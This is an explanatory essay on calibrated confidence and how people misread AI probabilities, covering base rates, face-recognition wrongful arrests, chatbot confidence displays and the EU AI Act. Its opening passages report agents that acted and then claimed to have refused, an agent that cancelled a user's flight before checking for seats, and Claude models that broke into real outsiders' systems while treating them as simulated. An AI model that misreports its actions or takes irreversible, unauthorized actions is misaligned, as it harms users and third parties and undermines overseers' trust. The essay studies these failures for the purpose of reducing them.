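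Some agents acted and then claimed to have refused. In a related failure, a user asked an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. The agent cancelled the flight, found no suitable seat, and reported that it couldn't complete the booking, leaving the user with no flight. Because the final message alone would not reveal such failures, Liu and colleagues also check the record of what the agent did.

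A model doesn't need precise probabilities to decide whether to look for seats before cancelling a flight. Suppose there is a 20% chance that no suitable seat exists. If losing both flights counts as a loss of 50 and looking up the available seats counts as a loss of 0.1, cancelling first has an expected loss of 10, while looking first has a loss of only 0.1. Looking first would be worthwhile even if the chance were only 1%.

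The results call for some caution because a language model generated the tasks, another judged the agents' final messages, and each agent tried each task only once. Three people who checked a sample of 100 pairs rated 94% to 98% of them well designed, so bad tasks can't explain most of the failures. The benchmark doesn't vary how serious a mistake would be, so it tests whether an agent notices a reason to stop but not whether it weighs that reason correctly.

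### When the simulation might be real

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which an agent had to judge whether its surroundings were real. The company was testing how well Claude models from 2026 could break into computer systems. The instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, and they broke into real systems belonging to outsiders. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

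The rule for answering questions also applies here. Suppose that success in a simulation gains 1 point, harm to a real target costs 100, and stopping scores 0. If *r* is the probability that the target is real, going ahead has an expected score of

(1 − r) · 1 − r · 100 = 1 − 101r.

This is negative when *r* is above 1/101, or about 1%. An agent that is 95% sure it is in a simulation should stop, because going ahead would lose 4.05 points on average. The numbers are invented, but the threshold stays low whenever real harm is scored as far worse than a failed test.

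Fairly weak evidence can cross such a threshold. Suppose the instructions leave only a 0.1% chance that the target is real. If the agent then sees something 20 times as likely in a real system as in a simulated one, Bayes' rule raises that chance to about 2%. The agent should then stop, even though the target is still almost certainly simulated. An agent that acts on whichever state is most likely will carry on, which is the same mistake as leaving a scan in the queue because there is probably no bleed.

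Discounting evidence is a failure to update a probability, whereas recklessness suggests too little weight on the consequences of being wrong. Both can produce the same behaviour, but better calibration would help only with the first, and the studies of question answering suggest that recklessness is common. Developers could test for recklessness by telling an agent the chance that its target is real and seeing whether it stops at the right point, as Moon did with the chance that an answer was correct.

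Instead of going ahead or giving up, the agent may do better to ask the people running the test whether the target is real. If asking carries a penalty of 0.1 and always gets a correct answer, it is the best choice whenever the chance that the target is real is between 0.1% and 90%. The agent can then finish the test if the target is simulated, so the developer loses very little from its caution.

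## How people misread reported confidence

Many systems report a probability or raise an alert and leave the decision to a person. Even if the probability is well calibrated, the person may misinterpret it and make a worse decision than the system would have made alone.

### A 30% chance of what?

People can easily attach a percentage to the wrong event. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York to choose whether the forecast in the title means that it will rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow.

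The last answer is correct. When weather conditions are like today's, at least a little rain falls the next day in three cases out of ten. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose this answer, compared with between a fifth and a third of the people in each European city. The most popular answer in the European cities was "30% of the time", and people there judged the correct answer the worst of the three. Some people had other interpretations, for instance that three in ten meteorologists expected rain. Both popular mistakes imply that it will certainly rain and that only the place or duration is uncertain.

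Experience with such forecasts helped only a little. Dutch forecasts had included the chance of rain since 1975, yet people in Amsterdam did far worse than people in New York. The Dutch weather institute's website paired chances of 30–70% with rain "in some places", which encourages readers to confuse probability with area. Psychologist Susan Joslyn later described the same confusion of probability with area or time in the United States, according to the University of Washington (2009).

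Misreading a rain forecast made little difference to when people said they would take an umbrella. On average, those who understood the forecast would take one at a 56% chance of rain, compared with 54% for those who thought the percentage described how much of the time it would rain and 51% for those who thought it described how much of the region would get rain. Misreading a probability can matter more in medicine. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac gave them a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients have one. Many patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters, and the news made them anxious.

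### What 99% accuracy means for one flag

Suppose a detector scans a crowd for people on a watch list, who make up one in 1,000 of those it sees. It is right about 99% of the people on the list and 99% of everyone else. If it flags someone, it is tempting to conclude that this person is 99% likely to be on the list. The real figure is about 9%, as the expected results for 100,000 people show:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
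|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Not on the list | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

The detector raises 1,098 flags, and 99 of them are right. It wrongly flags only 1% of the people who aren't on the list, but there are so many of these people that false flags outnumber true ones ten to one.

The 99% is the chance of a flag if the person is on the list, but a guard needs the chance that a flagged person is on the list. A flag is 99 times as likely for someone on the list as for someone else, so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds that the person is on the list by 99, from 1:999 to 99:999. If one person in 100 were on the list, half the flags would be right. If one in 10,000 were, only about 1% would be. Similarly, the share of the Würzburg software's flags that were right fell from 74% to about 33% in the imagined clinic where bleeds were rarer.

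Catching more of the people on the list would barely help. Even if the detector found all 100, only 9.1% of its flags would be right. Reducing the rate of false flags from 1% to 0.1% would raise the figure to about 50%.

A flag that is right 9% of the time can still be useful, because it raises the probability from 0.1% to 9%. That may well be enough to justify asking someone for identification, but it is far from enough to justify an arrest.

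### A similarity score is not a probability

People also misread the percentage that face recognition software reports as a probability. It measures how similar two photos are, so a score of 80% does not mean there is an 80% chance that they show the same person.

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare photos of every member of the US Congress with 25,000 police mugshots. The ACLU's *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* reports that people of colour made up a disproportionate share of the false matches. The ACLU used Amazon's default setting, which counts two photos as a match if they score 80% or more. Roll Call's *Amazon Facial Recognition Mistakes 28 Members in Mugshot Test* (2018) correctly calls this a similarity score, but BuzzFeed wrongly described the threshold as the "percentage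 likelihood" of a match.

The software compared 535 members of Congress with 25,000 mugshots, making about 13 million comparisons. If each of the 28 members it matched had one false match, it was wrong about only two pairs of photos in every million. Yet if no member of Congress was in the mugshot collection, every match it reported was wrong, whatever its confidence score.

Whether a match is right depends on how likely the person was to be in the database before the search, which the similarity score doesn't measure. Suppose a program always finds a culprit whose photo is in the database, and wrongly matches somebody else in 20% of searches where it isn't. If half of all culprits are in the database, 83% of the matches are right, but if only 5% are, that falls to 21%. The similarity scores could be the same in both cases.

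Amazon objected to the ACLU's threshold. A spokesperson told BuzzFeed that 80% was acceptable for photos of hot dogs and chairs, but that the company advised police to use at least 95%. Biometric Update's *Amazon dismisses ACLU criticism of its facial recognition technology* reports that Matt Wood, a senior manager at Amazon's cloud business, then recommended 99% for police. The ACLU replied that Amazon's own website showed an 80% score for verifying users by their faces. The ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test* adds that in 2017 Amazon and an Oregon sheriff's office had published instructions for searching arrest photos with an 85% threshold.

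Amazon was right that the threshold should depend on the use, and a higher one would have produced fewer false matches. But a police force that left the default in place would have been searching for suspects with a threshold Amazon considered suitable for identifying hot dogs. Even with a higher threshold, the score is not a probability. An officer who reads a 99% score as near certainty makes the same mistake as one who reads 80% as "probably him", and is likely to act on it with more conviction. If false matches are more common for some groups, the same score is weaker evidence against their members.

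### From a match to an arrest

CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) describes one of more than a dozen wrongful arrests in recent years that involved the technology. In 2023, police arrested a man named Dillon on suspicion of trying to lure a child out of a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. Dillon said he had been over 300 miles away. The main evidence against this alibi was a software match between his photo and an image of the suspect. The authorities later cleared him, and in June 2026 he joined an ACLU lawsuit against the police.

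US Marshals arrested Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025 after a false facial recognition match. She is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million (TechSpot, *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*, 2026). Her complaint alleges that the police treated the match as sufficient grounds for arrest, without any corroborating evidence (McConvey, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, 2026).

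Corroboration matters because targets are rare. If a second, independent test as accurate as the watch-list detector also flagged a person, the chance that they were on the list would rise from 9% to 91%. A detective who compares the two photos by eye adds much less, because this check is not independent of the software, which has already picked out someone who looks like the suspect. Phone records or a bank statement can show where a person was, and their errors are unrelated to the person's face.

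In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky took a similar view in *Osorio v. Kilmer*. Police in Florence had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024 after a face recognition match, and prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports the judge's view that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also found that the detective did not have immunity at this stage. The ruling only allows the lawsuit to continue, and the detective denies wrongdoing.

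According to Osorio's complaint, the Florence police already had a policy that a match is only a lead and can't establish identity by itself. The rule sensibly requires more evidence for an arrest, which does great harm if the match is wrong, than for following up a lead, which does little. The complaint alleges that the detective didn't adequately verify the identity, so a written rule may not be enough if officers still believe that a match proves identity. A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill that would limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

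### Alerts and silence

An alert means only that a score has passed a threshold. The scan reader's threshold is 5%, so a scan with a 6% chance of a bleed sets off the same alarm as one with a 99% chance. A radiologist who assumes that every alarm means a bleed will often be wrong. It would also be wrong to conclude from the false alarms that the program is broken, since it is supposed to raise many of them when missing a bleed is so much worse than raising a false alarm.

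People can misread the absence of an alert just as easily. The scan reader stays silent whether the chance of a bleed is 4% or 0.01%. Its silence should be more reassuring if it misses fewer cases. When the Würzburg software raised no alert, the chance of a bleed was less than a tenth of what it had been before the software read the scan. When Epic's old sepsis model raised no alert, the chance of sepsis was still 5.4%, down from 6.6%, so a nurse had little reason to relax.

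Silence may also mean that the system hasn't decided yet, as in the seconds before Uber's late alert at Tempe.

### "You double-checked"

People disagree about what a language model's "confidence" means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users in the United States and showed them designs that displayed the model's confidence. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the response was right. Others took it to be the share of the response that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the same interview.

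An answer's reported confidence can mean the chance that the whole answer is right or the share of its claims expected to be true, and these can be far apart. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, each with an independent 97% chance of being true. The chance that all ten are true is only about 74%, so a system could accurately report either 74% or 97%, depending on which meaning it uses.

One participant thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". This is the most dangerous misreading, because it leads people to skip a check that might have caught an error. A language model can state 95% confidence without having looked anything up. Such misreadings do occur, but eight interviews are too few to estimate how common they are.

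The researchers also surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Nearly 95% said they verified chatbot answers some of the time, though only 14 people said they always did. Asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked among their least common methods, well below searching online or reading the sources it gave. Even so, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about a medical question.

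In the final part of the study, 5,151 people each saw a screenshot of one chatbot conversation about house plant care, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The chatbot's answer was either right or wrong. It appeared with no indicator, with source icons, or with one of several displays of high or low confidence, including 85% and 30%. Participants then rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

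Answers with a high-confidence display averaged 3.77, and those with a low-confidence display averaged 3.62. The difference would probably have been much larger if people had read 85% and 30% as chances of being right. The analysis found no sign that the effect depended on the type of display, so percentages seem to have worked no better than words. This may be because each person saw only one conversation and had no other confidence level for comparison. People weren't much better at judging the answers themselves, since right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62.

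After the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, trust fell further among people who had seen high confidence than among those who had seen low confidence. One interviewee had said that a confident mistake would probably make them stop using AI, which treats confidence as a guarantee. A well-calibrated system will be wrong on about 15% of the answers it gives with 85% confidence, so a single mistake is very little evidence of whether its confidence is trustworthy.

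### Fluent answers

Most chatbot answers don't include a confidence score, so people judge the model's confidence from its wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well this works in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They used token probabilities to record how confident three models were in their answers, then showed 301 participants answers with the models' explanations. Each participant estimated the chance that each of 40 answers was right.

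In the first experiment, people saw the models' unedited explanations. The table gives the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones, using either the model's own confidence or people's estimates.

| | Model's confidence | People's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models therefore had information about their own reliability that was mostly missing from their explanations. People also tended to overestimate how often the models were right.

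A second experiment varied how the explanations opened ("I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure") and whether they were long, short or missing. People sensibly gave lower estimates when the model expressed doubt. But they also gave higher estimates when the explanations were longer, which didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

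The study's design may partly explain the overestimates. The researchers chose questions that spread the models' confidence evenly from low to high, so the models got only 50–63% of them right. Someone who knew that chatbots usually do better than that would have looked overconfident in this experiment. The design doesn't explain as easily why people had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. The models are now old, and newer ones may express uncertainty differently, but readers still can't see token probabilities in the text.

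A friendly manner may have a similar effect. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar had 477 people ask a question of what they believed was a new health assistant, and it gave them false information. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that people found the assistant more credible when it was more conversational, even when it told them blatant falsehoods, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

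### Less accurate and more confident

The mere presence of an answer can also make people more confident. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon, and could always decline to answer. Some could also consult an AI model. The researchers chose questions that this model almost always got wrong.

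In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people with it 6%. In the second experiment, researchers also asked 812 people how confident they were, from 0 to 100. Half of them earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

| | Declined to answer | Right | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 17% | 28% | 30 |
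| AI, no payment | 1% | 10% | 76 |
| No AI, payment | 21% | 33% | 38 |
| AI, payment | 2% | 17% | 74 |

Without payment, access to the AI reduced right answers by almost two-thirds and made confidence about two and a half times as high. The people who declined presumably reported little confidence, which probably explains some of the rise, but there were too few of them to explain most of it. Since right answers fell, the AI must also have led some people to give up an answer they would have got right.

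Payment made people somewhat more careful. They consulted the AI less often and got more answers right. Rewards and penalties were equal, so people should have answered only when they were more than 50% confident. But by these figures, the group with the AI lost about 6 cents per question, and the group without it lost about 1 cent. Both groups would have done better by never answering, as would many of the language models tested with penalties.

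Their willingness to answer was reasonable given what they believed. With an average confidence of 74, most of them presumably thought they were well above the threshold. Their mistake was overestimating their chance of being right, so telling such people to be more cautious about when to answer would address only part of the problem.

In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines. Without payment, the share of questions that people declined fell from 35% to 1%, so the effect doesn't depend on people choosing to ask the AI.

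Marcoccia and colleagues designed the questions so that the advice would be wrong, so the drop in accuracy cannot be generalized to all AI advice. Participants could not have known this, and it is sensible to follow an adviser that is usually reliable. When the researchers tried the questions on newer models, including GPT-5.5, those models often got most of them right. No one has tested whether advice that is usually right would reduce "I don't know" answers as much. Such advice would do less harm, but the occasional wrong answer might be even harder to notice.

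### Turning down good advice

People sometimes make the opposite mistake. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. After answering each one, participants saw a suggestion from a simulated AI, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The suggestion was right for half the puzzles.

People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the confidence label fitted the suggestion (high for a right answer, low for a wrong one), but by only 2 points when the label was misleading. People accepted wrong suggestions labelled with high confidence and rejected right ones labelled with low confidence. They took the labels at face value, so it would be unfair to call this a misreading. The labels were unreliable. Excluding the five puzzles with medium confidence, they fitted the suggestion in 8 of 15 cases, barely better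 than chance.

In another experiment, people rejected advice that was accurate and confident. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, showed 373 people short statements, half of them lies, about events such as car accidents, together with a simulated lie detector's verdicts. One version of the detector was right 89% of the time and the other 54%. Participants gave their own verdicts on the same 100-point scale as the detector, from certain lie to certain truth.

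When the accurate detector labeled a statement a lie, people's ratings were on average 17 points closer to "true" than its own, but when it labeled a statement true, their ratings were only 3 points closer to "lie". The more confident the detector was that a statement was a lie, the further people moved from its rating. The accurate detector alone separated lies from truths with an AUROC of 0.90, while the people who used it reached 0.76, so their corrections lost much of its ability to tell the two apart.

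Some of this could arise because people who prefer the middle of the scale will end up further from an extreme verdict than from a mild one. But that would apply equally to confident verdicts of "true", and for those, disagreement didn't grow with the detector's confidence. People who thought they were better than the detector at spotting lies also departed from it more, although earlier research has found that most people detect lies no better than chance.

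Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume by default that others are honest, and that they hesitate to accuse someone because a false accusation does harm. That harm is a good reason to require a higher probability of lying before accusing anyone, but it doesn't make the statement more likely to be true. Lowering the estimated probability of lying as well as raising the threshold would count the same concern twice, as in Douglas's example of the rat livers.

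## Reporting uncertainty so that people decide better

People can like a display of uncertainty, or trust a system more because of it, and still make the same mistakes. The fairest way to compare displays is to measure how often people decide correctly after seeing them and how serious their errors are.

### Numbers, frequencies and words

The simplest display is a percentage, which has little effect on its own. In the chatbot study described earlier, people rated answers only slightly higher when the display showed high confidence than when it showed low confidence, and percentages seemed to work no better than words.

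A *natural frequency* replaces the percentage with a count, such as "of 1,098 people the detector flags, 99 are on the list". Counts help most when readers must combine a base rate with an error rate. McDowell and Jacobs (2017), in *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning*, pooled 35 articles on such puzzles. Even with frequencies, only about 24% of people solved them, compared with about 4% with percentages. The puzzles tested arithmetic rather than decisions, and a program that knows the base rate can do that arithmetic itself and report that about 9% of the people flagged are on the list.

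Wording also affects whether people follow advice. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers if these began "I'm not sure, but...". The impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." worked less well. Phrases like these don't correspond to a fixed probability, so a doctor can't compare them with a 5% threshold.

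### Marking the doubtful parts of an answer

A chatbot's answer may contain both a well-known fact and a guess, and a single score doesn't show which is which. In May 2026, Villavicencio and colleagues reported an experiment that tested more detailed ways of showing uncertainty. They gave 192 people who didn't work in medicine eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, and another saw one score per answer. A third group saw a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, and a fourth saw words shaded according to their token probabilities. Everyone could follow links or search the web before deciding.

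| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One score | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Score per step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Shaded words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

Shading raised people's agreement with the AI's right and wrong answers by about the same amount, 6 percentage points, so the two effects cancelled out. The differences in accuracy were all small enough to be due to chance.

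People consulted outside sources less often when they saw a diagram with scores on the reasoning steps. They clicked links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without a display, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. They seem to have studied the diagram instead, which is a weaker check when the same model produced both the answer and the scores. The direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size, because the paper elsewhere gives click rates of 12% for right answers and 20% for wrong ones, which can't average to 32%.

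The displays also used different measures of uncertainty (token probabilities for words, stated percentages for the others), so the experiment can't isolate the effect of detail. The researchers deliberately kept answers with poor uncertainty scores to reflect how current models behave. Changing how the scores are displayed won't help much if they barely separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Trials of prediction sets

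A prediction set gives people a shortlist of possible answers. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), Cresswell and colleagues ran a randomised trial that compared conformal sets with fixed-length lists designed to contain the right answer equally often. People were more accurate with the conformal sets, probably because their length varies. A conformal set is short when the model is confident, which leaves fewer wrong options, and a long one indicates that the case is hard.

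The benefit of showing people prediction sets depends on the task. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) found that on easy images, a set of possible labels was no better than the model's single best guess, and sometimes worse. Sets helped with images unlike the model's training data, especially when the sets were small.

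People may also do better if they can't choose an option outside the prediction set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) found this in a study of 2,751 people, reported in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*. The restriction does limit accuracy, since people can't be right more than 95% of the time if the sets contain the right answer 95% of the time. But if people choose an option outside the set in 100 cases, and the set contains the right answer in 90 of them, at least 90 of those choices are wrong.

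### Why discrimination can matter more than calibration

Someone who has both their own answer and a machine's must decide which to keep. Suppose a person is right on 70% of cases, however confident the machine is, and can work with one of two systems:

- System A is right 75% of the time and always reports 75%.
- System B is right 70% of the time. On half the cases it reports 95% and is right on 95% of them. On the rest it reports 45% and is right on 45%.

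Both systems are perfectly calibrated. With system A, the person should always follow the advice, and will be right 75% of the time. With system B, they should follow the advice when the system reports high confidence and otherwise keep their own answer, which makes them right in 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 70% = 82.5% of cases. System B is more useful to this person even though it is less accurate on its own.

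It would be just as useful if it reported 99% and 60%, because a calibration error does harm only when it moves a number across a threshold, here the person's own 70%. If it reported 99% and 80%, someone who took the numbers at face value would always follow it and be right in only 70% of cases. Engineers can often correct such errors by rescaling the scores, but rescaling would not make system A's constant 75% informative.

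Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call this ability to separate one's own right answers from wrong ones *metacognitive sensitivity*. They measure it by AUROC, which is 0.5 for system A and about 0.8 for system B. Their rule is to switch to the AI's answer once its confidence implies a higher chance of being right than one's own. If the person is right with probability *h* on every case and the AI with probability *m*, and the AI's confidence follows certain bell-shaped curves, the rule gives an accuracy of

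h · [m · Φ(r) + (1 − m) · Φ(r + d)] + m · [1 − Φ(r)],

where r = (logit h − logit m) / d − d / 2. Here *d* is the gap between the AI's confidence when right and when wrong, in standard deviations, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and logit is the logarithm of the odds. The first term covers cases where people keep their own answer, and the second covers cases where they follow the AI and it is right.

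Li and Steyvers then had 110 people watch moving dots and name the most common of four colours. Each person gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then revise their own answer. Unaided, they were right 55% of the time. The table compares their final accuracy with the formula's result for *h* = 55%.

| AI's accuracy | AI's AUROC | Formula | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
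| 66% | 0.50 | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 76% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 77% | 78% |

The last system was no more accurate than the people it advised, yet it helped them more than three systems that were right 66% of the time. But participants saw the correct answer after each of 100 trials, so they could learn how well the AI's confidence predicted whether it was right. Many real users never get that feedback. An AUROC of 0.99 is also far above the 0.75 to 0.78 that token probabilities reached in Steyvers's earlier study of language models. And a person who is only guessing should follow the AI every time, so only its accuracy matters to them.

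### When calibrated confidence leaves no sensible rule

Even a calibrated probability that discriminates well can be hard to combine with one's own judgement. Suppose a radiologist first decides whether each of 1,000 scans looks suspicious, and a program then gives each scan a 3% or 10% chance of a bleed. The table shows how many scans turn out to have a bleed.

| | Program reports 3% | Program reports 10% |
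|---|---|---|
| Radiologist not suspicious | 0 of 500 | 39 of 300 (13%) |
| Radiologist suspicious | 18 of 100 (18%) | 1 of 100 (1%) |

The program is perfectly calibrated (18 of 600 is 3%, and 40 of 400 is 10%). The radiologist's suspicion is also informative, since 9.5% of the suspicious scans show a bleed and only 4.9% of the others do. But at the 5% alarm threshold, the best policy is to raise the alarm when either the program gives a 10% risk or the radiologist is suspicious, and to wait when both are true. This could happen if both mistook harmless calcium deposits for bleeds.

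That policy is counterintuitive, but its total loss is 362. Among policies in which more suspicion never leads to less caution, the best one raises the alarm whenever either is worried, and its total loss is 442.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that infinitely many such cases exist. They call a user rational if higher confidence, whether the user's own or the AI's, never makes the user less willing to act. The term is slightly unfair, because someone who had seen the table above would be right to break this rule. But users see individual cases, not the table, and the rule plausibly describes how they behave.

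To fix this, they require *human alignment*, meaning that whenever both the person's confidence and the program's are at least as high in one group of cases as in another, the true frequency is at least as high too. Some common-sense policy is then optimal. If the condition fails by a small amount α, the best such policy loses at most 20.5 × α per scan at the running example's costs, or about 0.2 when α is one percentage point.

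Developers can achieve alignment by calibrating the program separately for each level of the person's confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. The radiologist would record a first impression, and the program would then report 0%, 18%, 13% or 1%, as in the table. This method needs enough past cases at every confidence level. The reported number already includes the radiologist's impression, so a radiologist who adjusts it towards that impression counts the same evidence twice.

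The evidence that alignment helps people is still thin. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analysed 15,063 existing judgements by 471 people on four tasks. People with AI advice outperformed the AI alone only at recognising cities, the best-aligned task, and only slightly (an AUROC of 0.847 against 0.844). They fell short of the AI by only 0.001 at guessing incomes, the worst-aligned task, but by 0.047 at dating paintings, which was much better aligned. Something besides alignment must therefore matter. The researchers want an experiment that varies alignment within a single task.

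### Exaggerating on purpose

If people ignore moderately confident advice, a developer could report higher confidence than the AI has. Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022) describes experiments by Kailas Vodrahalli, Tobias Gerstenberg and James Zou on the same four kinds of task. People often changed their answers when the AI was 80–90% confident, but tended to ignore its advice when it was 60–70% confident. The researchers inflated the AI's reported confidence for about half the participants, such as from 70% to 80%. Accuracy rose by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and a second group, in the United Kingdom, showed the same effect.

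Inflating the AI's reported confidence worked because the AI was better than the participants at these tasks. If a person is right 60% of the time and ignores advice with reported confidence below 80%, an AI that is right 70% of the time does not help them if it reports 70% confidence. If it reports 80%, they follow it and their accuracy rises to 70%. But a person who is right 75% of the time would lose 5 percentage points of accuracy by following the same inflated advice.

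The most obvious objection to exaggerating confidence is that the reported number is false, and people may use it for something the developer didn't foresee. Exaggerating a scan reader's confidence that there is no bleed could turn a 10% chance of a bleed into 1.2%, as a temperature of 0.5 did earlier. A hospital with a 5% threshold would then wrongly leave the scan in the queue. This problem couldn't arise in the experiments, because their tasks rewarded all right answers equally.

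Exaggeration should also lose its effect over time. Regular users who notice that "80%" answers are right 70% of the time will start to read 80% as 70%, and go back to ignoring it. The developer could exaggerate more, but users could adjust again, and those who learn that the number was inflated on purpose may stop believing the system at all.

Zou replies that even well-calibrated advice can't prevent bad outcomes if people ignore it. He and his colleagues also limit the proposal to systems that advise people, and would keep calibrated probabilities for systems that act largely on their own. His reply is a fair answer to anyone who thinks calibration is enough, but it doesn't justify giving people a false number if a true statement would work as well.

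### Showing which side of the threshold a case is on

In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) tested such a statement with 150 loan specialists, who decided whether to approve applications and earned 10 cents for each correct decision. Some saw no AI score, some saw the score as a probability, and others saw only whether it was above a stated threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%.

Approving a bad loan and refusing a good one cost the specialists the same, so the right threshold was 50%. Specialists who saw only whether the probability was above or below 50% were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the probability itself, and 6 points more accurate than those without AI. They also decided about 7% faster than those who saw the probability.

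Withholding information helped because the specialists didn't weigh it well. A specialist who sees a 55% score might wrongly refuse the applicant. If the message says only "above 50%", the specialist can't distinguish that applicant from others at 70% or 90%, whom they would approve. The message is true, and the specialist still makes the final decision. The choice of threshold mattered, since the other two did worse.

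By the paper's estimate, the 4 points closed 40% of the gap between the specialists who saw probabilities and an ideal decision maker, leaving about 6 points. In this experiment, the loan file contained no useful information that the AI hadn't already used, so specialists would have come closest to the ideal by always following the message. This doesn't apply to someone with useful knowledge of their own. With system B above, a bare "yes" would hide the difference between 95% and 45% that made the system worth consulting.

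A system that reads scans could show both the probability and the threshold for raising an alarm, for example "10% chance of a bleed; this hospital raises the alarm at 5%". That would prevent a doctor from taking 10% as reassurance, and let a doctor with more information disagree. The loan trial didn't test this combination, so a hospital should compare it with the simpler message before adopting it.

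### What the EU AI Act asks for

Three articles of the European Union's AI Act concern what users learn about the reliability of "high-risk" systems. *Article 13* requires a system's instructions to state its accuracy, the metrics used to measure it and any foreseeable circumstances that could change it. When appropriate, the instructions must also give the system's performance for specific groups of people and help users interpret its output.

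The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The system's design must also help them stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. For remote biometric identification, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though lawmakers can waive this requirement for police and border control where they consider it disproportionate. The right to override also seems to rule out forcing people to choose from a prediction set, even where that restriction makes their choices more accurate.

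Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, accuracy must be "appropriate", and the provider must declare its level and the relevant metrics.

These rules don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometric identification and credit scoring. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. A scan reader would probably fall in this second group. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025),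 a timeline updated in October 2026, only one of the supporting standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then.

None of the three articles mentions calibration or decision thresholds. A provider can declare high accuracy even for a program that misses every bleed. The articles don't specify who should choose the alarm threshold, or require anyone to record how many false alarms they consider as bad as one missed bleed. The duty to help users interpret the output could reasonably cover both, and the unfinished standards could spell this out. The articles also don't require providers to test whether people decide better with the system's display than without it. A provider could warn users about automation bias and still ship a display like the shaded words, which made people accept more wrong answers.
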